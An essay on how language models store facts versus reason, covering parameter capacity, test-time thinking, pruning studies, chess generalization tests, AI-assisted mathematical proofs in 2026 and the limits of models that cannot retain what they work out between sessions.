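Someone who can multiply doesn't need to remember that 412 × 367 is 151,204. A short procedure replaces a table of all 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers. But no procedure gives the year a museum opened, so a model has to store that year or do without it.

Bojie Li (2026) estimates in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* how much information such a fact contains. If a founding date could fall anywhere within about 500 years, recording the year takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. The dates of 810,000 museums would take about 7.3 million bits. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier estimated, from experiments with invented facts, that a well-trained model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the museum dates would occupy about 3.6 million parameters, and a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes.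 A later estimate is 3.6 bits per parameter, so the exact capacity is uncertain, but on either estimate it has a limit that better training cannot remove.

Reasoning doesn't seem to require a fixed number of parameters. By one estimate, capability per parameter on general benchmarks has doubled about every three and a half months. Bojie Li tested whether the same holds for facts, using 1,400 questions that ranged from common knowledge to the specialities of researchers whose work had 10 to 50 citations. Among 93 models with published sizes, size alone accounted for 91% of the variance in scores, and each doubling in size added about the same number of points. Release date made almost no difference. Scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the benchmark trend would predict 1.29.

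The relationship with size is probably a little weaker than it looks. To remove ambiguous questions, Li dropped any that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, and this favours questions on which bigger models do better. I doubt this explains much of such a strong relationship.

Similarly, Tian Jin and colleagues found in 2023 that as a model is shrunk, it loses its recall of facts before it loses in-context learning, the ability to use information and examples supplied with the question.

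Some designs partly separate storage from computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, but only a few of them process any one token. Adding experts therefore gives the model more parameters for storage while the computation per token stays nearly the same. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) reports that as experts were added, memorisation kept improving while reasoning levelled off. It also proves that models with experts of a certain width cannot solve some problems about networks of connected points, however many experts they have, although an ordinary model only slightly wider can.

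In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) similarly found that, among models that predicted their training text equally well, those that did more computation per token reasoned better. Performance on memory tasks improved with the total number of parameters, whereas reasoning was best at a particular ratio of data to parameters. In Li's data, the total number of parameters in mixture-of-experts models also predicted factual knowledge better than the number used for each token (67% of the variance versus 41%).

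### What does thinking longer add?

Inference-time compute is the computation a trained model spends working on a question before it answers, usually by writing out its reasoning. On mathematics it can transform a model. An unofficial summary of benchmark results, *DeepSeek V4* (2026), gives scores for V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with thinking switched off and at its maximum:

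| | No thinking | Maximum thinking | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apex Shortlist (hard mathematics) | 9.2% | 90.2% | 89% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions on many subjects) | 82.9% | 87.5% | 27% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because a model that starts at 82.9% has little room to improve. MMLU-Pro also contains questions that require some reasoning, so it doesn't measure recall alone.

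Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, explain why recall should benefit less. Suppose a model's training contained nothing about when a certain museum opened. It can think for a second or a year and will still have about a 1 in 500 chance of naming the right date. In the notation of information theory,

I(truth; answer) ≤ I(truth; model)

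where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An answer that depends only on the model cannot reveal more about the truth than the model already contains.

They then had 14 models answer factual questions from memory with different amounts of thinking. For most of them, more thinking brought no consistent gain in accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much and scored almost the same. Some models gave more wrong answers. On one test, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300. Most of the new errors were on questions the models had declined to answer with less thinking. In one transcript, a model first suggested that a researcher might have received an honour in 2005, then became fairly sure of it without finding any evidence.

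On a set of hard research questions, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41% to 53% when it had a search tool. Without the tool, its accuracy didn't change even with nearly twenty times as much reasoning.

That would make a neat division, with thinking for reasoning and parameters for facts, but thinking does help models recall facts they have already stored. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, used models whose reasoning they could switch on and off, and asked simple questions that needed no chain of deductions. They also tried replacing the reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated over and over. These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

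| What came before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Meaningless filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Most of the gain on a single attempt came from filler text with no content, probably because every extra token gives the model another round of computation in which to find the answer. When the model had up to 100 attempts at each question, though, filler never did as well as real reasoning, while a short list of related facts recovered most of the benefit. For example, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order.

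This way of remembering is risky because the related facts may be wrong too. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26% when at least one was false. Part of that gap exists because hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured storage and recall separately. Using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

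In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion. Size did much less for recall, and a growing share of the larger models' errors concerned facts they had stored. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and only 5% to 20% of those that were not stored. (Some of the latter were probably lucky guesses, or stored facts that the test had missed.)

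GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the Wikipedia facts. This is consistent with Li's finding that knowledge still grows with model size, because facts in Wikipedia are well known compared with the speciality of a rarely cited researcher. Large models have learned nearly all of what is in Wikipedia but are still far from learning all the obscure facts.

The results of Zhao and colleagues are also compatible with the other two studies. They note that switching thinking on can help, but that the gains level off as models think for longer. Better training might change this. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling models to think step by step raised one model's scores on factual questions by a little over a point but did not improve the models' mathematics. This is probably because developers have rewarded models for reasoning well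 about mathematics and have given less attention to how they retrieve stored knowledge.

### Removing memorised text from a model

If a model stores facts in some of its weights and reasons with others, damaging the first set should leave reasoning intact. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, using OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A model's weights form large tables of numbers, and each table can be written as a sum of simpler tables, called directions. The researchers wanted to remove the directions used mainly to recite memorised text.

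They identified these by their curvature, which is how sharply the model's errors grow when someone shifts the weights slightly along a direction, averaged over about 20 million tokens of text. The averaging is what makes the method work. Suppose there are 1,000 passages, and a shift along one direction adds 1 unit of error to every passage. Its average is 1. A shift along another direction adds 100 units to a single memorised passage and nothing to the rest, so its average is only 0.1, even though that passage depends on it completely. Merullo and colleagues kept the directions with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, in three of the model's later layers. They removed the others and tested the model again:

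| Type of task | Performance kept | An example, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76% to 81% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with the relevant page: 76% to 72% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | TriviaQA from memory: 78% to 65% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K school problems: 68% to 45% |
| Recitation | 3–16% | Passages from the training text: 99.9% to 3.4% |

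The two versions of TriviaQA are the cleanest comparison because they test the same sort of knowledge. The edited model lost 13 points when it had to answer from memory and 4 points when it could read the answer. So it had lost some knowledge but could still interpret the questions and find information.

Arithmetic is hard to classify as either knowledge or reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model followed the same plan as the original but got the addition wrong. The problem says that Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both models wrote the same steps and set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but the original answered 260 and the edited model answered 220.

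Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations and cannot tell which is right. The model may have memorised the sums, which is feasible because there are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, and storing all their sums would take a negligible part of 7 billion parameters. In that case arithmetic belongs with crystallized intelligence and the two-way split holds, although much of what people call mathematical reasoning then counts as knowledge. Alternatively, the model may calculate the sums, using precise machinery that few other tasks need. Such machinery would have low average curvature without being a store of facts, so it would fit neither half of the split.

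The method sorts directions by how widely the model uses them, which only partly matches the difference between reasoning and knowledge. Accuracy hardly changed for common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for a rare kind, the names of companies' chief executives, though a psychologist would call both crystallized. The edit seems to have separated the general-purpose parts of the model, which logic depends on, from the specialised parts needed for rare facts and arithmetic.

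This also matters for the benchmarks that researchers use. Ilić and Gignac chose GSM8K as one of their three tests of fluid reasoning, and here scores on it fell more than scores on closed-book trivia.

Knowledge may not be a single thing in these models either, since a model can evidently lose much of its memorised text and keep most of its facts. Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with an earlier method that learns to suppress particular passages. The earlier method cut recitation of training text to 6%, while the model kept 98% of its TriviaQA score and 90% of its GSM8K score. But it was much less thorough on a set of famous quotations, leaving 60% intact where the curvature edit left 16%.

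### Can damage spare recall and harm reasoning?

An edit that harms recall and spares logic doesn't prove that the two use different parts of the model, because recall may simply be more fragile. A stronger test would also find damage with the opposite effect. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for both in Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They identified the parts that were more active during recall or during reasoning, then disabled each group in turn:

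| Parts disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Other parts, same number | −2% | −2% |

Separate mechanisms would produce this pattern, but the evidence for the pattern is weak. There were only 30 questions of each kind, so a drop of 15 percentage points is only four or five questions. One of the reasoning questions asks which continent Paris is in, given that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe. Any model that has learned basic facts about Paris can answer that from memory.

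Fartale and colleagues also conclude that early layers handle recall and late ones handle reasoning. Their list of consistently specialised layers doesn't fit this, since it assigns layers 1, 2 and 18 to reasoning and layers as late as 19 and 25 to recall. The abstract mentions three families of models, but the experiments used only one model.

Other researchers had proposed that a single direction in a model's internal activity separates reasoning from recall, and some had used it as a fixed guide for further training. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested whether that direction stays the same. The study used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and 400 questions, half from mathematics tests and half from trivia tests. At each layer, Nabi averaged the model's activity separately over the mathematics and trivia questions, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction. At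 the best layer, a question's position along this direction alone correctly classified 99.75% of the questions.

Nabi then examined a version of the model trained on school mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Classification was still 99.5% accurate, but the direction had moved. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.45 across the layers, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. A direction found before this training would therefore be a poor guide to the distinction afterwards.

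It is doubtful, though, that the distinction was between reasoning and recall. A simple program that looked only at the words in the questions could sort 96% of them correctly. Nabi acknowledges that the direction may separate mathematical vocabulary from the names of people and places. Nabi also didn't disable anything in the model, so the study cannot show that the model uses this direction to reason or to remember.

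Individually, the studies of models' internal parts are less convincing than the studies of model size. Experiments that remove weights show that recall can suffer while logic survives, but nobody has yet tested enough questions to be sure that the reverse can happen.

### Buying knowledge and reasoning separately

Developers can exploit the difference between knowledge and reasoning without settling where a model stores its facts. DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes, Pro and the smaller Flash, which uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters on each token. According to DeepSeek, Flash reasons about as well as Pro when given a larger thinking budget, but falls behind on pure knowledge. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company says it expected the knowledge gap because a model with more parameters retains more of its training data.

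Flash then improved without getting larger. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Flash outperformed Pro on independent tests after a new round of fine-tuning on the same architecture. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a later version reached a rating of 3471 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, compared with 3348 for Pro.

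A developer who wants a model to know more can therefore add parameters, perhaps as extra experts, or give it a search tool. One who wants it to reason better can train it on more problems or let it think longer on each question. The effects overlap somewhat, because longer thinking also helps a model recall what it has stored, and a larger model often reasons better. But the costs differ enough that a company can sell a model that is strong in either knowledge or reasoning and comparatively weak in the other.

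A developer can enlarge a model's store of facts, but a person cannot choose a larger memory before starting school. A student can choose whether to spend an evening on vocabulary or logic puzzles, and can take longer over a hard question. Among people with similar schooling, a large vocabulary is usually a sign of good reasoning. Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model, however, can raise its score on a knowledge test without improving its reasoning.

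## Are current AI models mostly crystallized intelligence?

A language model could be poor at novel problems and still do well at almost everything people ask of it, if its training covered those requests. Some people who follow AI closely suspect that current models are roughly like this. They accept that models do more than repeat their training text, but they claim that a model's skill in a field depends mainly on how much relevant training it had there, and that models cope much worse with unfamiliar fields than people of similar skill would.

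A teenager who does very well on the SAT, a US university admissions test, could probably learn most office jobs within months. Language models reached high SAT scores years ago but stayed mediocre at many of those jobs. On the view that their intelligence is mostly crystallized, this is because their training prepared them much better for exams than for office work.

If that is right, progress should be uneven. Companies will improve their models fastest where they can collect data or generate practice problems, especially where a computer can check the answers, as in programming. Other fields will improve more slowly until someone does the same work for them. Epoch AI estimates that developers will use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, after which they would depend even more on specialised data.

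Some successes on tests of novelty also seem to rely partly on familiarity with the test. ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the digit 3 green and 6 magenta while solving ARC puzzles. ARC uses those colours for those digits, but the model had received only the digits. Its training data had evidently included the ARC format, even if it had not included those particular puzzles.

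One reason for doubt is that models have improved in many fields at once, which suggests they are learning some general skills. Training can also teach habits such as trying an easy case first or abandoning an approach that isn't working. These habits are crystallized in origin because the model learns them from data, but they are most useful on problems it has never seen. People learn such habits too, which is partly why Humphreys defined intelligence as an acquired repertoire.

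"Mostly" is also hard to define. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that verbatim memories, rough rules of thumb and compact general procedures all exist within the same model. They recommend asking which of these handles a given task, and the answer can differ between tasks.

### Chess positions that nobody has played

Outsiders rarely know what a model trained on, but in chess they can make a good guess, because databases record millions of games. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, built three sets of 500 positions:

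| Set | How they made it |
|---|---|
| Openings | Each position occurs in at least 1,000 recorded games between strong players |
| Scrambled openings | Each side makes ten random legal moves from the start, and the result is not in the database |
| Random boards | The two kings and up to ten other pieces per side go on random squares |

They described each position to the models in standard text notation and asked for the best move. A chess engine then measured how much the chosen move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, up to a maximum of 1,000. An illegal move counted as 1,000. These are the average losses for three generations of OpenAI's models, with the share of illegal moves in brackets:

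| Model | Openings | Scrambled openings | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 648 (63%) | 893 (82%) | 989 (96%) |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 175 (14%) | 514 (28%) | 849 (68%) |
| GPT-5 (2025), minimal reasoning | 56 (3%) | 441 (21%) | 838 (65%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12%) |

Every model played worse as the positions became less familiar. On random boards, the models without extended reasoning did no better than a program that picks legal moves at random, even when the researchers counted only the models' legal moves. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, at their lowest reasoning settings, showed the same decline. Their illegal moves rose from 2% and 0.2% in the openings to 72% and 52% on random boards. (A length limit cut off many of Claude's answers. Without those, its figure for random boards is 54%.)

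Pleiss and colleagues give most weight to the illegal moves. An unfamiliar position may well be harder to play, but the rules are the same in every position, so a player who has learned them should still follow them. They cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which novices and experts had to detect checks (attacks on the king). Unfamiliar notation slowed the players down, but they still made errors less than 1% of the time.

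One rule matters far more on random boards than usual, which weakens this argument. A player in check must get out of it immediately, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. The player to move was in check on 54% of the random boards but in only 0.4% of the openings. In one position where it was in check, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured a piece with its knight and left its king under attack. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves on 22% of the random boards where it was in check, but on only about 1% of the others. So it followed the other rules almost perfectly in positions it is very unlikely to have seen before. GPT-4o had trouble with more than check. Even when it wasn't in check, its rate of illegal moves rose from 33% in scrambled openings to 52% on random boards.

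The quality of the moves is harder to interpret, because the three sets may differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. Leela Chess Zero is a specialised program that never made an illegal move, but its average losses also ranged from 4 to 54 across the sets. That variation could reflect either difficulty or familiarity, since Leela learned by playing games against itself and random boards are unusual for it too. A comparison with people playing the same positions would help, but the study doesn't include one.

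Reasoning helped a great deal everywhere. GPT-5 used roughly 17,000 tokens on random boards and 3,400 in openings. Pleiss and colleagues calculate that each 1,000 tokens reduced its loss by 22.5% in openings but only 3.8% on random boards. They conclude that reasoning currently works mainly by amplifying memorization.

That conclusion depends on measuring the gain in percentages. In the table, reasoning reduces the loss per move by about 46 hundredths of a pawn in openings and about 551 on random boards. Per 1,000 tokens, the reduction is about 13 in openings and 33 on random boards, which reverses the ranking by percentage. Neither measure is obviously right, since GPT-5 had little left to improve in the openings. Because the ranking depends on the unit, the result is weak evidence about what reasoning does.

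The same caution applies to the finding that progress on unfamiliar positions is slowing. The loss on random boards hardly fell between GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. But extended reasoning was a large part of what OpenAI added between the two models, and with it the loss fell by two-thirds.

The study is good evidence that models without extended reasoning rely heavily on familiar patterns. It is much weaker evidence about the best current systems, because it included no model released after February 2026 and tested only GPT-5 with extended reasoning.

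### Proofs that were in no training set

The mathematical results of 2026 are the strongest argument against the mostly-crystallized view, because a model cannot recall a proof that nobody has written. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how quickly these results came. In May, an OpenAI model resolved a fairly well-known conjecture about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids, and in October it released 706 significant results at once.

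On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports checking all 175,187 files and then confirming the result with a second, independently written checker.

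Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas. In his announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting and found the right situation in which to try them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof adapts an older argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov about a related problem. This required a long chain of repeated constructions, and Claude suggested its length.

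Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a discovery with less human involvement. A 3-SAT problem has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The solver has to decide whether any combination of values meets every condition. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so 30 variables give about a billion. Faster methods than checking every combination existed, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2 raised to some fixed fraction of n. On 16 October, with no human input, an internal Claude model found an algorithm that, for large enough n, takes fewer steps than 2 raised to any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

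The 3-SAT result is particularly hard to explain as recall because it contradicted the prevailing view in the training text. Computer scientists had for years used the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a working assumption, and it implies that no subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT exists. Mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so a model could have learned that conclusion from its training text and lacked only the proof.

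Someone who thinks models are mostly crystallized can reply that Claude recalled the methods, even if it didn't recall the answer. The 3-SAT paper cites 92 works, including research on tensors and a survey of the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Few people know all of that material well. In a March interview, the mathematician Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A system that has read about every area is unusually well placed to find such connections.

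Extensive knowledge therefore probably contributed a lot. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because working out which ideas fit together is reasoning by any ordinary definition. Human mathematicians also build new proofs largely from existing methods.

The Claude model produced 14 million tokens, or roughly 10 million words, on its way to the core algorithm. No person could write that much about one problem in any reasonable time. The result shows that the model can solve a very hard novel problem, but not that it reasons as efficiently as a person.

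Judging by successes alone can also mislead. If a company tries thousands of open problems and announces only the ones its model solves, outsiders learn little about how the model would do on a problem chosen beforehand. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof around 2035. This is a good answer for the Riemann hypothesis, but it doesn't give a success rate for the rest of mathematics.

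### From mathematics to other fields

Solving a novel problem in mathematics demonstrates fluid intelligence, but it isn't transfer, because developers train their models intensively on mathematics. Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a new result in a field the model was trained on. Williams raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

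Yudkowsky expects much wider consequences, arguing that the methods behind the proof should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research itself. This is mainly a prediction about what developers can do. Suppose a company writes software that tests circuit designs, trains a model against it, and gets an excellent circuit designer. The company's method has carried over from mathematics to electronics, but the model needed new training. The model's breadth has increased, but the result doesn't show how well it would do in a field without such training. If companies can do this quickly for every field that matters commercially, most customers won't notice that the model needed training for each one.

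Ordinary professional work is harder to test automatically. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as human work would be graded. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

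A mostly crystallized system would be expected to reuse existing ideas, but there are other explanations for the reuse. A model working on 3-SAT can test ideas by trying to prove that they work, and can reject hundreds of bad ones this way. It has no comparable way to test whether a research plan is interesting, so it may be able to produce original plans but not identify the good ones. A model that stops at its first attempt has also done far less work than the one that wrote 14 million tokens.

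Planning research isn't an unfamiliar field for these models either, since their training text includes an enormous number of research papers. Poor results there show that a model can be weak in a field its training covered heavily, but not how well it would do in a field that is new to it. The tests of office work and the mathematical proofs therefore leave transfer about equally uncertain.

Hong also found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's tasks, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train for them. Two models can therefore have nearly the same breadth on the benchmarks but differ considerably in work the benchmarks leave out.

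The best models' abilities now often differ only modestly between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics score and 164 on its software engineering score, where Fable 5.1 had 167. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Anthropic's newest model is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. The model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but Mollick finds these gaps harder to describe now that they no longer come from simple errors. This makes the strong version of the mostly-crystallized claim less plausible, though a model could reach that level through very wide training.

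### Knowledge first, reasoning later

In Cattell's investment theory, fluid ability comes first and a child uses it to acquire knowledge. Developers build language models in roughly the opposite order. A model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Developers then train it to reason by giving it problems and rewarding the attempts that reach the right answer.

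The second stage depends on the first, because a model that never finds the right answer has nothing to learn from. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and training can make the model more likely to solve the problem that way. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000, all 64 attempts will fail about 94% of the time. A model that already knows more mathematics will succeed more often at the start, so developers can use its knowledge to train its reasoning on harder problems.

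A model can also develop general procedures from memorised examples within a single stage of training. Beckmann and Queloz describe a phenomenon called grokking, in which a model seems to only memorise its examples for a long time, then quite suddenly begins to get new ones right. For example, a model learning sums on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2, could store all 144 sums, or it could learn to add the numbers and subtract 12 when the total exceeds 12. The second method takes less space and works for sums the model hasn't seen. Measures of the model's internal complexity usually fall during this change, which suggests that a rule has replaced at least some of the memorised examples.

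Reasoning can produce knowledge in machines too, and Google DeepMind's Go programs are a clear example. AlphaGo began with a neural network trained on expert human games to suggest promising moves. During a game, a search program followed those suggestions several moves ahead to see where they led. The network's immediate suggestions resemble crystallized intelligence, and the improvement from searching resembles fluid intelligence.

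DeepMind then used the system's own games to train it further. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that started with only the rules, trained its network on the results of each search. Suppose the network gives move A a 60% chance of being best and move B 40%. The search examines 1,000 continuations and spends 800 of them on B because B keeps turning out better. Training then moves the network's estimates towards 20% for A and 80% for B. In similar positions, the network now rates B higher from the outset, so the search can start from that better guess and look for an even better move.

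This is the nearest machine counterpart to investment. The system works out a result slowly, and training then builds the result into its weights. Developers of language models do much the same when they have a model generate many solutions, keep those that pass a check, and train the next version on them. This works best where the check is reliable. The rules of Go determine who won and Lean can confirm a proof, but nobody has an equally dependable check for a research plan, so training a model on its own plans might reinforce its mistakes.

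The process can also turn a fluid problem into a crystallized one between two versions of the same model. The first version may need an hour of reasoning to solve it, while the second may recognize the solution at once. Their answers will look identical, as Ruth's and Karl's did.

### Why models lose what they work out

A language model's parameters do not change during ordinary use. Everything it works out exists only in the text of that session, and the next session starts without it. Suppose a model needs 20,000 tokens of reasoning to understand a company's strange filing system. An employee would work this out once, but the model has to do it again every session, which comes to 2 million tokens over 100 sessions. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage under the CHC-based definition of AGI.

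Weak fluid intelligence is a much bigger handicap without lasting memory. A slow learner who remembers what she learns can become very good at a job in a year, but a model that retains nothing between sessions has to rely on its original training and whatever it can work out in the current session.

The simplest remedy is to have the model write notes. If it summarises the filing system in 200 tokens and rereads the summary each time, the 100 sessions take about 40,000 tokens in total. Preserving the model's earlier reasoning can work better than notes, as it did for GPT-6 Astra in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But both methods keep information outside the model, so the model has to reread it. They also work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as playing the piano, where notes from lessons can't replace practice.

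Continual learning would let a model keep changing its parameters as it gains experience. But the same parameters support many different abilities, so adjusting them for a new task can damage an old one. Developers can limit this damage by mixing old material into the new training, but each update then takes more computation. They also have to decide which experiences to keep, since a model that learned from every conversation would pick up its users' errors. In 2026, models still carry experience forward mainly through saved notes and periodic retraining by the developer, and neither lets a model build skill steadily the way an employee does on the job.

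The 3-SAT algorithm shows how indirect the process still is. Reasoning through those 14 million tokens would not by itself have changed the parameters of the model that found it. Other models can learn the algorithm if their developers include Anthropic's paper in the training text; otherwise, they have to read the paper to use it.
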